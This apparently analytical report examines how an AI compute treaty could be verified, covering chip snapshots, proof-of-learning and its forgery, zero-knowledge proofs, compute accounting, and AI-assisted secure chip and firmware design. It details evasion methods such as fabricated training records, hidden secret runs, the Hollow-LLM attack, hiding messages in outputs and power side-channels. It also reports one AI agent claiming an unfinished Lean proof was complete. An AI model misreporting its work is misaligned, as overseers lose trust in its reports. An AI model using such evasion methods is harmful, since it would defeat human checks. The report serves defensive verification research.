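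Shavit also calculated how many chips inspectors would have to examine, assuming that each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average and that inspectors want a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run within a month of its end. With 10 million H100s in the world, they would need to examine about 6,000 chips a year to catch runs of roughly 10²⁶ FLOP and about 77,000 to catch runs of 10²⁵. There are now roughly four times as many chips, so the numbers rise to about 24,000 and 310,000. If one inspector can examine 1,000 chips a year, as Shavit assumes, catching the larger runs would take about 24 inspectors and catching the smaller ones about 310. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. The calculation covers only runs that reach twice the limit, because a snapshot taken before a run crosses the limit doesn't show a violation.

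A developer could report one long run as many short ones, each starting where the last ended. Shavit would therefore require every run to start from random weights that the verifier can regenerate from a short code. Shavit also suggests that developers commit to their training data in advance by logging its hash. This doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of its own training data during the run.

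### How to forge a training record

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) introduced the idea of re-running in *Proof-of-Learning* to help developers show that they had trained a model and hadn't stolen it. They argued that forging the record of a training run should take at least as much work as training. Repeated runs never match exactly, for reasons explained below, so their verifier accepts a segment if the re-run ends within a set distance of the recorded checkpoint. To save work, it repeats only the segments in which the weights changed most. If a thief joins a random starting model to a stolen finished one, the weights change enormously where the two meet, so the verifier would check that segment first.

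A thief can hide the leap between the two models by dividing it into tiny steps. Say the models are 100 units apart, the false record has 1,000 segments, and the verifier tolerates an error of 0.5. The thief invents checkpoints 0.1 apart along a straight line between the models, and doctors the data so that training on it hardly changes the model. When the verifier repeats a segment, the model barely moves and ends about 0.1 from the recorded checkpoint, within the tolerance.

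Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that an earlier attack of this type worked only against a careless verifier, such as one that allowed a 10% error after 100 steps. Tightening both settings tenfold stopped it. The team, which included several of the inventors of proof-of-learning, then built cheaper attacks that worked across different settings. They also showed that a forger can control which segments the verifier repeats, for example by including a few genuine segments with large changes when the verifier repeats only those with the largest changes.

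Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody can build a provably secure version without a better theory of how neural networks learn. A verifier would need to know two things that were unknown: how much honest runs vary, in order to set the tolerance, and whether someone who has the finished model can work out a plausible route to it using less compute than training took.

A treaty makes forging a training record easier in some ways and harder in others. Shavit points out that a cheating state has the true record to work from and may be willing to spend more on the forgery than it spent on training. But it has to submit its record before it knows which tests the verifier will run, and the verifier can keep some tests secret, as the IAEA does.

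Some newer designs make developers commit to the record during training. In *SciCheck* (2026), designed for checking scientific results, a researcher hashes all the checkpoints from one stage of training, combines the hashes into a single short one, and publishes it. Only the segments drawn for checking need to stay on disk, which also eases the storage problem. *SciCheck* compares the error in a repeated segment with the distance the model was supposed to move. By that measure, the thief's segments of 0.1 units are wrong by 100%. *Training Witnesses* (2026) commits to the weights, the data and the optimiser's state (the running values it uses to adjust the weights) at every step, so that anybody can challenge a step later. These designs don't settle the theoretical questions, but they give a forger much less time to prepare.

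A verifier may also want to know what data went into a model, for example if a treaty bans training on cyberattack code. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) presents tests based on the fact that a model briefly does better on examples it has just seen. If a checkpoint shows no such improvement on the data listed for the preceding steps, the list is probably false. The tests caught all the forgeries known at the time. ZkAudit hides the data completely. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the developer commits to the dataset and the weights and proves that training on the dataset produced the weights. Auditors can later ask questions about both without seeing either.

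### Why two honest runs disagree

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which a chip adds them can affect the answer. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that amounts to adding 65,504, 0.001, −65,504 and 0.001. Nvidia's A100 gets the right answer, 0.002, as a chip would if it cancelled the two large numbers first. Nvidia's L40S gets 0, as a chip would if it added each small number to a large one and lost it to rounding. Over many training steps, such differences can produce noticeably different models.

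Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, warns that an operator could exploit the resulting tolerance to hide messages in a model's outputs or run unreported work alongside the declared work. Forcing every chip to calculate in a fixed order removes the differences but can slow the chips considerably. An earlier proposal, recording how each intermediate result was rounded, takes a lot of storage.

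Work in 2026 has made exact repetition more realistic. Badash and colleagues tested Nvidia's chips to work out the order in which they add and round, then wrote software that copies this behaviour on an ordinary processor. The software exactly reproduced the results of large matrix multiplications, the main operation in training, from three generations of GPU. The verifier only has to know which GPU the developer used. Cankaya repeated inference exactly on different hardware, provided the operator had recorded the right information. Neither method slows the original computation. *EigenAI* (2026) also gets exact results for inference but requires everybody to use the same type of GPU.

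If a training run could be repeated exactly, verifiers would not need to allow a tolerance, and the tiny-steps forgery would no longer work. Nobody in this group has yet repeated a frontier training run exactly. Thousands of chips add their results together at every step, so engineers would also have to fix or record the order of those additions. Even with exact results, a developer could in theory work backwards from a finished model to a plausible training history.

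### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for a trusted cluster. The developer publishes a short file that anyone can use to check that the calculation was done correctly, without learning the weights or the data.

Such proofs rely on the fact that checking a calculation can take far less computation than doing it. Suppose a developer says that multiplying two large tables of numbers, A and B, gives a third, C. If each table has 10,000 rows and columns, the multiplication takes a trillion small steps. To check the result, a verifier can pick a random list of 10,000 numbers, multiply it by B and then by A, and compare the result with the same list multiplied by C. This takes 300 million steps, and a false C almost never passes. Proof systems for AI use a more elaborate version of this check. The developer first commits to all the numbers with a cryptographic fingerprint,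 so the verifier can pose random challenges without seeing the numbers. The guarantee depends on cryptographic assumptions that advances in codebreaking, including by AI, could weaken.

Producing the proof is slow because it has to cover every intermediate value. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that the proof systems also calculate with whole numbers of up to about 256 bits, while AI chips are built for 8 or 16 bits. One training step on a model with 7 billion weights uses about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and it fits on one chip only because the software handles the layers one at a time.

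Proofs of training have covered models with up to 13 billion weights, but only for fine-tuning, in which a developer adapts a finished model. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. Proofs of full training, in which all the weights change, have reached only about 10 million weights, according to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

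| What the proof covers | Weights in the model | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|
| One step of full training (Kaizen, 2024) | 10 million | 15 minutes |
| One fine-tuning step, measured by Xia and colleagues | 7 billion | 4 minutes |
| One fine-tuning step, measured by Xia and colleagues | 13 billion | 5½ minutes |
| A finished model's test result, estimated by Liang and colleagues | 13 billion | 2 minutes |

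Liao and colleagues put the time needed to prove a fine-tuning step at about 1,000 times that of the ordinary step. Xia and colleagues ran the same system and measured 5,000 times for short texts and 11,100 times for texts of 2,048 tokens. The slowdown would probably be worse for full training. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step and estimates that training only an add-on to the model makes the proof about ten times smaller.

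A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 83 million chip-hours. The world's roughly 40 million H100-equivalents supply about 350 billion chip-hours a year. The figures in the table apply if all of these chips work on the proof.

| Slowdown | Chip-hours to prove the run | Time for all the world's AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 83 billion | 3 months |
| 11,100 times | 920 billion | 2.6 years |
| 111,000 times | 9.2 trillion | 26 years |

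Proving a whole run this way would be impractical, but a verifier could check a random sample. If the developer committed to everything that entered and left each chip in every second of the run, the verifier could ask for proofs of 300 random chip-seconds. At a slowdown of 11,100, those proofs would take about 925 chip-hours, a tiny fraction of the 83 million. Most of the added work would then come from the commitments. Xia and colleagues cite a system that records the data passing between blocks of a model during fine-tuning. It adds 11% to 36% overhead to training, and for a model with 14 billion weights it stores up to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples. Sampling also has the same weakness as re-running, since 300 random checks would almost certainly miss a single false link in a very long record.

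Liang and colleagues have the developer prove how well a finished model does on test questions, which is easier than proving what happened in training. The developer commits to the model before the auditor chooses the questions. This could enforce a rule about what a model can do, but it proves nothing about how much compute went into training.

Zero-knowledge proofs of training hide the data and the weights, but the verifier has to know the training procedure to check it, as *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out. That procedure is often a trade secret. A verifier who only wants an answer to one question about secret code might prefer to have a trusted program, or an AI, read the code inside a sealed machine.

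### The hours that no proof covers

A perfect proof that one run stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP doesn't rule out a second run on the same chips. The verifier still needs compute accounting for the rest of their time. Suppose a site with 100,000 H100s submits these accounts for one year:

| Use | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Three training runs just under 10²⁶ FLOP | 250 |
| Answering users' questions | 400 |
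| Small experiments | 120 |
| Idle or under repair | 70 |
| Unexplained | 36 |

If chips reach a third of their rated speed in training, a forbidden run takes about 83 million chip-hours, so the 36 million unexplained chip-hours are too few for one. But if better software lets the developer reach 45%, each of the three declared runs took only about 62 million. That frees about 65 million chip-hours, enough for a secret fourth run at the same speed. The verifier could still repeat any segment of the three declared runs and find it correct.

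Xia and colleagues (2026) describe a more extreme trick, the Hollow-LLM attack. An operator picks weights for a huge model that reduce its calculation to that of a much smaller one, and a zero-knowledge proof of the huge model's answer still passes. The operator could claim 400 million chip-hours for serving the huge model, do a fraction of the work, and use the remaining hours for something else.

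Shavit's snapshots would help against both tricks, because a chip working on a secret run would log a slice that fits no declared transcript. The snapshots depend on trustworthy firmware on nearly every chip. Shavit also concedes that chips cannot easily distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt. Exempting 13,000 H100s would leave enough unmonitored chips for a nine-month training run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

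Verifiers could also try to recognise training from the outside, for example by its power use. Scher and Thiergart call this workload classification and expect it to be difficult against a state, which can disguise one kind of work as another. They think it might be feasible if inspectors could see the code temporarily, because the inspectors could then take reference measurements of each kind of work at that site.

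### Six layers

Baker and colleagues combine these methods into one system. They divide verification into four tasks: checking that declared models and outputs came from the declared process, checking that those models have the required properties, accounting for the use of known data centres, and ruling out hidden ones. They describe six layers, each of which could in principle do all four tasks alone, so a cheat would have to defeat all six at once.

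| Layer | What it does | What is missing or uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Log what each chip does | A way to check code that somebody has deliberately obscured; well-tested open designs; chip makers willing to use them |
| Network taps | Copy the data that chips exchange and compare it with the declared work | The taps, and a method for showing that a cluster did only the declared work |
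| Sensors such as power meters | Measure total activity, while a trusted cluster re-runs samples | Tests that catch forged code and data; good estimates of how fast an honest run should be |
| Whistleblowers | Report violations | How many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Reveal inconsistencies | How well staff can lie |
| Intelligence agencies | Look for all kinds of violation | Findings that other countries can check |

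Network taps and sensors would suit existing chips best, since inspectors could add some versions to chips they don't trust. Like Shavit's scheme, taps and sensors still need trusted clusters. Baker and colleagues found a plausible approach to every technical problem they identified, but nobody has built or attacked a working version of most of these approaches.

### Theory, speed and engineering

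More money or staff would help with some obstacles more than others. Forgery is a theoretical problem: researchers don't know whether someone who has the finished model can always fabricate a training history using little compute, and hiring more engineers wouldn't necessarily settle the question. Recognising deliberately obscured code is a similar problem. AI is most likely to help with problems like these, where it might find answers that people alone would not find in time. A treaty could still go ahead without those answers if its members accepted secret tests, commitments made during training, and a good chance, rather than a certainty, of catching a forger.

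The main obstacle to using zero-knowledge proofs is speed. To prove a whole run with a tenth of the compute used to train it, developers would have to cut a slowdown of 11,100 times by a factor of about 110,000. Speeding up individual parts of a proof system helps less than the advertised gains suggest. Xia and colleagues cite a system that made one stage of a proof eight times faster but the whole proof only 1.3 to 1.6 times faster. They made four improvements to another system and cut its time from 29.1 seconds to 29.0. Only three of the 20 hardware accelerators they reviewed had been tested on neural networks, so there may be easy gains left. Proofs of inference are improving quickly. A system from 2024 needed about 0.4 seconds per token for a model with 13 billion weights, and the company Attestable now reports about 0.02 seconds per token for a model with 31 billion, on a faster chip.

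Most of the rest is engineering work on logging firmware, storage, network taps, sensors and exact re-running. None of it needs a scientific breakthrough, and programmers could write much of it with today's AI agents. The trusted cluster is the hardest part, because each side must hand its secrets to computers that the other side also helped choose and inspect. Scher and Thiergart call that "a tall order".

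## How much can AI help to engineer secure chips and firmware?

Building licences, guarantee processors or logging firmware requires specifying what the device must do, designing and testing its circuits, writing its firmware, and looking for flaws before an attacker does. Petrie and Aarne estimate that the guarantee processor alone would take 12 to 44 person-years. In 2026, AI agents did almost every one of these tasks at least once, though mostly on small chips or ordinary software.

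### Writing the specification

A specification is a precise description of what a device must do. The specification for Petrie's licensing firmware might start with the rule "the chip must not work without a valid licence". An engineer would then have to decide whether the chip may finish a calculation when its allowance runs out, and what happens if the power fails just after it has recorded a licence as used. The engineer would also have to decide how many bits to use for licence numbers. With 8 bits, the chip would run out of numbers after 255 weekly licences, a little under five years, and could never accept another.

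AI can help write formal specifications. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026), AI agents helped translate published cryptographic standards into Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. The translations follow the standards almost line by line so that experts can compare the two, and the team also ran them on official test cases.

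A treaty limit has no published standard behind it, but AI could help negotiators find gaps in it. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Hickey (2026), a specialist in machine-checked proof, describes writing down each aim in plain English, having AI agents look for contradictions and missing cases, and then answering the agents' questions. The answers became the requirements. This works for one person with one purpose, but two governments would have to agree on the answers.

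People also have to check the finished specification, because an AI that writes both the specification and the proof can make the proof easier by weakening the specification. For example, "After the allowance reaches zero, the chip accepts no new work" would be easy to prove, but a chip could satisfy it and still finish a three-month training job it had already started. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) therefore argues that reviewing and testing specifications matters more now that AI can write the proofs.

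### Designing the circuit

Chip designers describe a circuit in something like a programming language, and software turns the description into a layout for the factory. Sending off the finished layout is called tape-out. *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, reports that AI is cutting the usual 18 to 24 months of design work to less than a year. Its main example is Jalapeño, a chip for running AI models that OpenAI and Broadcom taped out in about nine months. Broadcom has long experience with custom chips, so it is hard to know how much of the speed came from AI.

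Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, the big suppliers of chip-design software, all offer AI agents. *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reports that the companies mean different things by "autonomous" and that all of them use their older tools to check the agents' work. Synopsys plans to make its seven agents generally available by the end of 2026 (Downing, 2026, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*). The suppliers' descriptions of their agents are weak evidence of how well the agents would design a security chip.

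Hickey's own project is much better documented. Using ordinary consumer subscriptions, Hickey directed five AI agents that took five weeks to design a small processor, write software for it, and produce proofs about both. Hickey wrote no circuit code. The design covers about a quarter of a square millimetre and went to Tiny Tapeout, a service that puts many people's small designs on shared silicon. In the first version submitted, 288 of the 902 flip-flops (cells that store one bit) came from designs that the agents had proved correct in Lean. The agents wrote the circuits for the other 614 in the ordinary way. The project is evidence that agents can design a small processor, but Hickey published before the factory had made the chips, so it doesn't show that the processor works.

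Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *From FIPS to FPGA with LLM Agents*, worked on a card that is closer to a verification chip. It creates secret keys, keeps them inside and signs messages with them. They used an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. AI agents adapted an earlier design to a newer card, writing or changing about 12,900 lines of circuit code. The card's interface could accept only 85 of the 285 official test cases, and the card passed all 85. The one human operator logged 19 hours of work over 15 weeks, which is a lower bound because the logs leave out waiting and work between tasks. Nobody did the same job without AI for comparison, so the team doesn't claim that AI saved time.

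An FPGA also suits AI-written designs because engineers can fix a mistake by loading a corrected design, whereas fixing a mistake in a finished chip means paying the factory to make it again. A team could therefore develop a guarantee processor on FPGAs and have it manufactured as a fixed chip only after experts had tried to break its security.

### Testing the circuit

When AI agents write both a circuit and its tests, the tests may miss the same things the agents missed in the design. To measure this, Park and colleagues used a software tool to make random one-bit changes to three parts of their design, then ran the existing tests on the 399 changed versions. The tests caught 303 of them, or 76%. Some of the other changes didn't affect the circuit's behaviour, so no test could have caught them. The team estimates that the tests caught 80% to 93% of the changes that mattered.

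By contrast, tests for other parts of the project caught all 402 faults that AI agents had planted, because the agents kept improving each test until it did. A perfect score on faults the agents chose is therefore weak evidence that the tests would catch other faults. But agents can use the random faults to improve their tests. One agent studied the faults that the tests had missed and wrote five new tests in under two hours, which raised the score for the weakest part of the design from 48% to 74% on a new set of faults.

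Ordinary tests can't find every security flaw, because a card can give the right answer every time and still expose a key. The older design had two such flaws, either of which let hostile software on the connected computer recover a protected key. AI agents eventually found both by reading the circuit code. Park and colleagues then gave fresh agents code with known flaws to test how reliably such agents could find flaws like these.

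| What the reviewing agents had to find | Sessions that found it |
|---|---|
| Each known flaw, when told which part of the design to read | 54 of 54 |
| Missing check on signatures, given the whole design and a plain request | 3 of 6 |
| Another missing check on signatures, under the same conditions | 1 of 6 |
| Newly planted signature flaws, when told which part to read | 20 of 20 |
| Newly planted key-protection flaws, when told which part to read | 3 of 20 |

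The agents found the planted flaw in only 3 of 20 sessions, and running more sessions might not help enough. They had five attempts at each of four flaws, and they missed two of the flaws every time. If every session had an independent 15% chance of finding a flaw, 19 sessions would find it about 95% of the time, but the chance may be much lower for some flaws.

Formal checks caught all four. These use software to consider every possible sequence of inputs, instead of the few thousand a test might try. Agents wrote the properties to check, and older software without AI checked them. One check proved that two parts of the card could never use a shared circuit at the same time. Such simultaneous use had caused one of the original flaws. The team added another check specially for the experiment, so catching all four partly reflects knowing what to look for. For a guarantee processor, engineers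 would have to list the ways a key could leak and write a check for each.

### Writing the firmware

AI agents write firmware well enough to be useful, but they make mistakes that ordinary tests don't catch. Park and colleagues' agents wrote start-up firmware that would have changed the settings of four processor pins. The error got through three rounds of review by AI agents, and other agents caught it two weeks later, before anybody had run the firmware. The agents also wrote an update tool with a recovery step that couldn't run after a failed start, which is when somebody would need it. The tool's tests missed this flaw, even though they had caught all 66 faults the agents planted in the tool. In licensing firmware, a similar mistake could leave every updated chip unusable until somebody repaired it by hand.

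Writing the code takes little effort, and most of the work goes into showing that it is correct. Ho and colleagues report that an agent now takes about a week to specify a new cryptographic algorithm, write the code and prove it correct, after which people spend a few days reviewing it. Licensing firmware would need some of the same algorithms to check signatures. It would also need code that controls the chip, and an AI agent needs the maker's documentation to write that code, just as an engineer does.

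### Proving the firmware correct

Proving software correct means writing a mathematical proof that it meets its specification for every possible input. A small program called a proof checker then confirms each step. Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle all include one. The work suits AI because the checker rejects any proof that contains a mistake.

The usual measure of the human effort verification takes is seL4, a kernel (the core of an operating system) small enough to prove correct. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) puts its size at about 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code, and its verification at about 22 person-years. *SafeJIT* (2026) gives about 20 person-years, of which about 11 went into the proof itself and the rest into frameworks and tools. The 22-year figure works out to only about 420 lines verified per person-year. Changes also took a lot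 of work, and *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* cites one that took about a person-year to verify again.

Proofcraft, a company that maintains the proofs for the seL4 kernel, finished the basic proof of correctness for 64-bit Arm processors in 2024. In August 2026, it finished a proof that the kernel stops programs on those processors from learning information they aren't authorised to have (Proofcraft, 2026).

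Until recently, AI could do only part of this work. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which AI proved 38% of a sample of theorems about a file system. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (March 2026) reported that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 both failed to prove a sample theorem from seL4.

By July 2026, Kan, Kan and Ertel had used a general programming agent to prove all 4,257 lemmas (intermediate theorems) in the core of Iris, a framework for reasoning about programs that run at the same time and share memory (*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*). Earlier AI systems had proved 12% to 48% of the theorems in easier collections. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, could try each lemma up to 30 times, and the Coq proof checker rejected any incorrect proof. This benchmark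 probably overstates how well the agent would do on a new project. Human proofs of these lemmas are public, so the model may have seen them in training. People had also already worked out which lemmas to prove, and in a new project that can be harder than proving them.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used AI agents to verify xv6, a small operating system used for teaching at MIT, down to the individual machine instructions. Its kernel has 6,657 lines of code, and the proof has about 1.6 million. The project took 102 days, including building the framework, and cost less than $3,000 in AI subscriptions, plus some rented servers. If both researchers worked on it every day, that is less than one person-year, compared with about 22 for seL4. The comparison favours xv6, since the seL4 team had to invent many of the methods and has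 proved security properties that the xv6 proof doesn't cover. But even if the xv6 project had taken ten times as much work, it would still have taken less than seL4.

The two researchers still typed about 160,000 words of instructions and designed the main abstractions themselves. The proof also exposed 11 bugs in xv6. One had gone unnoticed because developers had tested xv6 only on an emulator, which starts in a different memory mode from the one the processor's specification requires.

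Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated the proof 26 times as the code changed. The median update took 35 minutes of agent time, and the longest took 12 hours. For a verification regime, the speed of updates may matter more than the effort of the first proof, because firmware needs regular security fixes and a proof that takes a year to repair would always describe an old version.

AI agents have produced machine-checked proofs for several other systems since September, including some that people already use.

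| Work | What the agents proved | Is the code in use? |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, September | 16,700 lines of SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library | Partly: the SHA-3 and ML-KEM code is deployed, and the newer algorithms are experimental |
| Anthropic and Theorem, October | Security properties of 123 open-source libraries | Yes, though the proofs cover selected properties only |
| Zellic and V12, October | The behaviour of one complete Linux program | A demonstration |
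| Google DeepMind, November | Core protections of the Signal messaging app | A test program built around Signal's code |

Microsoft's work on SymCrypt is the most relevant to chip firmware. SymCrypt supplies most of the cryptography in Windows and has to run fast on several types of processor. Ho and colleagues say that, before AI agents became useful, they took about six months to verify one early layer of a new algorithm. They found minor flaws in the deployed code along the way.

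The other projects have narrower scope than their size suggests. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reports on the 123 libraries, which came from a Google project that tests open-source software. Each proof shows that the compiled library has certain security properties, not that it does its whole job correctly. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, describe more than three million lines of proof about Signal. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) gives a figure of 6.5 million and notes that the work covers messages between two people, not everything in Signal's library. AI produced the Linux proof with expert guidance, according to Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*. None of these projects dealt with firmware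 for an AI chip, but several dealt with code as long and intricate as a licence check is likely to be.

### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers only what its theorem states. The xv6 theorem rules out wrong output, but it doesn't guarantee that the system will produce any output or that one program can't learn another's data. Similarly, firmware that never let the chip run would satisfy "the chip must not work without a valid licence", so the specification also has to require that the chip work with a valid licence.

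The theorem also describes a mathematical model of the machine, which the real machine may not match. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used 77 test programs to compare their model with an emulator and two real processor designs, and found 35 differences. One of the real processors, unlike the emulator, kept running old instructions from its cache after the program in memory had changed. The researchers corrected the model where it mattered, but this kind of testing can't cover every case.

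The checker can also contain mistakes, and AI agents found flaws in Lean's checker in 2026. Lean now comes with four additional checkers, so a mistake in one is unlikely to appear in all of them (De Moura 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Users also have to make sure the proof is complete. One of the agents working on *SafeJIT* reported a lemma as proved when it still relied on a placeholder that lets Lean accept an unfinished proof. The agent found and fixed the gap in its next step, and anyone can detect such gaps by asking Lean which assumptions a theorem relies on.

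When an opponent holds the chip, the most serious gap is usually physical. For example, a chip might sign location challenges with RSA, an old and common signature method. It raises the challenge to a secret power, its private key, and keeps the remainder after dividing by a public number. The firmware reads the key one binary digit at a time, squaring the running result for each digit and also multiplying it by the challenge if the digit is 1. With a key of 11 (1011 in binary) and a challenge of 5, the running result is 5, then 5², 5⁵ and 5¹¹. Engineers can prove that the signature is correct for every challenge and every key.

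The chip's owner can still read the key by putting a probe on the power supply. The chip squares and multiplies for each 1 in the key but only squares for each 0. Squaring and multiplying draws power for longer, so a key of 1011 appears in the recording as long, short, long, long. A real key has thousands of digits, but the method is the same.

The obvious fix is to multiply every time and throw away the result when the digit is 0. The steps then take equally long, which engineers can prove too, but the two cases may still draw slightly different amounts of power. Say the difference is a fiftieth of the random noise in one recording. Averaging *n* recordings reduces the noise by a factor of √*n*, so with 10,000 recordings the difference is twice the remaining noise. If each signature takes 5 milliseconds, the owner can collect them in 50 seconds, unless the firmware limits how often the chip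 signs.

A proof can rule out a leak if the mathematical model of the chip includes it. *Granite* (2026) proves that a processor design meets a description of about 700 lines, which covers what each instruction does and what it may leak. Readers have to trust that description but not the processor's circuit code. To cover leaks through power use, a model would also have to describe how the finished silicon draws current, which depends on its layout and manufacture. *Rigorous Evaluation of Microarchitectural Side-Channels with Statistical Model Checking* (2025) notes that researchers only recently began to include side channels (leaks through timing and similar effects) in formal analysis.

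Ho and colleagues prove that SymCrypt is correct and test separately for timing leaks. Park and colleagues leave out physical attacks. Both choices make sense for ordinary products, whose owners usually want their keys to stay secret, but a verification chip has to keep its key secret from its owner.

### Searching for flaws

AI has also become very good at finding flaws in existing software. In April 2026, Anthropic began giving selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, to search their own code. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), these partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Anthropic also used the model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of the findings the model had rated serious, and confirmed 1,587 as real and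 1,094 as serious.

One flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptographic library used in billions of devices, let an attacker forge certificates, the signed files that prove a website is genuine. A chip that checks a signed licence depends on the same kind of code, so a similar flaw in its firmware would let owners write their own licences. Chip makers and outside experts would want to run such a search before any licensing firmware is released. Attackers can run the same search, so defenders benefit only from flaws they find and fix first.

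Repairs have been much slower than discovery. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of fixes for 629, about 12% (Anthropic's disclosure dashboard, 2026). In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was withholding details. He also disputed that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. Anthropic's explanation was that details would help attackers until users had installed the fixes, that volunteers maintain much of this software, and that some of them had asked for fewer reports.

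Results are better where the owner of the code has engineers ready to fix it. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox web browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity. Mozilla later found and fixed 271 flaws while testing Mythos Preview on a single version of Firefox. A chip maker is in much the same position, because it controls its own firmware and can pay people to repair it. Flaws in the silicon must be found before tape-out, and Park and colleagues' results suggest that AI reviewers will miss some of the subtle ones.

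### Speeding up proof software

Verification would benefit from faster software for checking proofs and especially for producing zero-knowledge proofs. AI agents are well suited to optimising such programs because speed is easy to measure and a machine-checked proof can show that the faster version still gives the same answers.

Under close human supervision, Claude wrote one of Lean's new checkers and a proof that the checker is consistent. The checker uses 31% fewer instructions than the official one, which would make it about 1.4 times as fast if instruction count is a fair measure of speed. After finishing the xv6 proof, Kaashoek and Zeldovich had an agent translate all of it from Rocq to Lean. The translation was half as long as the original and could be checked about five times faster.

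Zero-knowledge proofs would need to be roughly 110,000 times faster to prove a whole training run using a tenth as much compute as the training itself. That would take eight successive improvements as large as the one for xv6, each multiplying the last. Programmers don't usually get that much from rewriting existing methods, so it would probably take new mathematics, and perhaps stronger AI to find it. Agents can already help with proving a random sample of the run, which takes less compute and for which a fivefold speed-up would be useful but not essential.

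### What holds each job back

For most of the jobs, AI available in December 2026 can do much of the work, and something other than AI ability limits the rest.

| Job | What available AI can do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Draft it and find gaps | People have to agree on what the rule means |
| Circuit design | Build small chips and adapt existing designs | Access to chip makers' designs; experienced engineers |
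| Circuit testing | Write tests and formal checks | Subtle flaws that nobody thought to check for |
| Firmware | Write most of the code | The maker's documentation and signature |
| Proofs of firmware | Write nearly all of the proof | Experts who can judge the theorem and the model |
| Flaw search | Find flaws faster than people can fix them | Engineers to make the repairs |
| Faster proof software | Several-fold gains | New mathematics for proving whole runs |
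| Physical protection | Suggest designs and analyse measurements | Laboratories and time |

Experts are scarce. Huxiu reports that about 53% of semiconductor companies struggle to hire people who know advanced chip-design software. The successful AI projects also relied on people with rare expertise. Hickey has worked on proof systems for decades, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich are specialists in operating systems. AI lets each of them do far more, but someone without their training might not notice that a theorem was too weak. If a government wanted to verify several kinds of firmware at once, a shortage of such experts would probably limit it before a shortage of AI did.

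Chip makers' secrecy is a separate obstacle. According to Huxiu, real chip designs and the engineering experience behind them mostly stay inside the companies. An outside team with excellent AI would still have to guess how an Nvidia GPU manages its memory, and couldn't install its own firmware on the GPU without Nvidia's signature. Nvidia's engineers could use the same AI with full access. Outsiders would do better with open designs such as OpenTitan, or with a separate guarantee processor they design from scratch.

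Stronger AI would help most where available systems still fail or where nobody has tried them at full scale. An AI that reliably noticed a one-line flaw in the code that protects cryptographic keys would make design reviews much more useful. Nobody has shown that agents can design and verify a whole AI chip with 80 billion transistors without a large engineering team. Building a guarantee processor doesn't require that ability, because the processor is far smaller.

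Physical protection depends least on AI. Engineers have to make an enclosure, and specialists have to test it by attacking it with probes, lasers and X-ray machines. If a good enclosure takes three attempts, and each version takes two months to make and two months to attack, the work takes a year however quickly AI produces the drawings. AI could shorten the work only by getting the design right in fewer attempts.

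## Could an AI be the inspector, and would rival states trust an AI's work?

Engineers could do most of that design, testing and proof work without AI, but more slowly. Inspection is different because the inspector has to understand a rival's secrets and then forget them.

Suppose a company declares that 10,000 of its H100s spent a month answering users' questions, and a verifier suspects that they were training a model. An ordinary program can count operations and compare hashes, but it can't judge whether unfamiliar code is disguised training. A human expert often could, but would learn how the company's software works. Harack and colleagues point out that an operator can wipe a computer's memory and show that it has done so, which isn't possible with a person's memory. They think human inspectors might have to be barred from working for any state or major AI company for some years, or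 in extreme cases live at an isolated site for years.

Inspectors would also have a lot of code to read. If a site ran 1,000 new pieces of code a day and an expert needed two hours for each, checking them all would take 250 experts working eight-hour days.

### A sealed inspection, step by step

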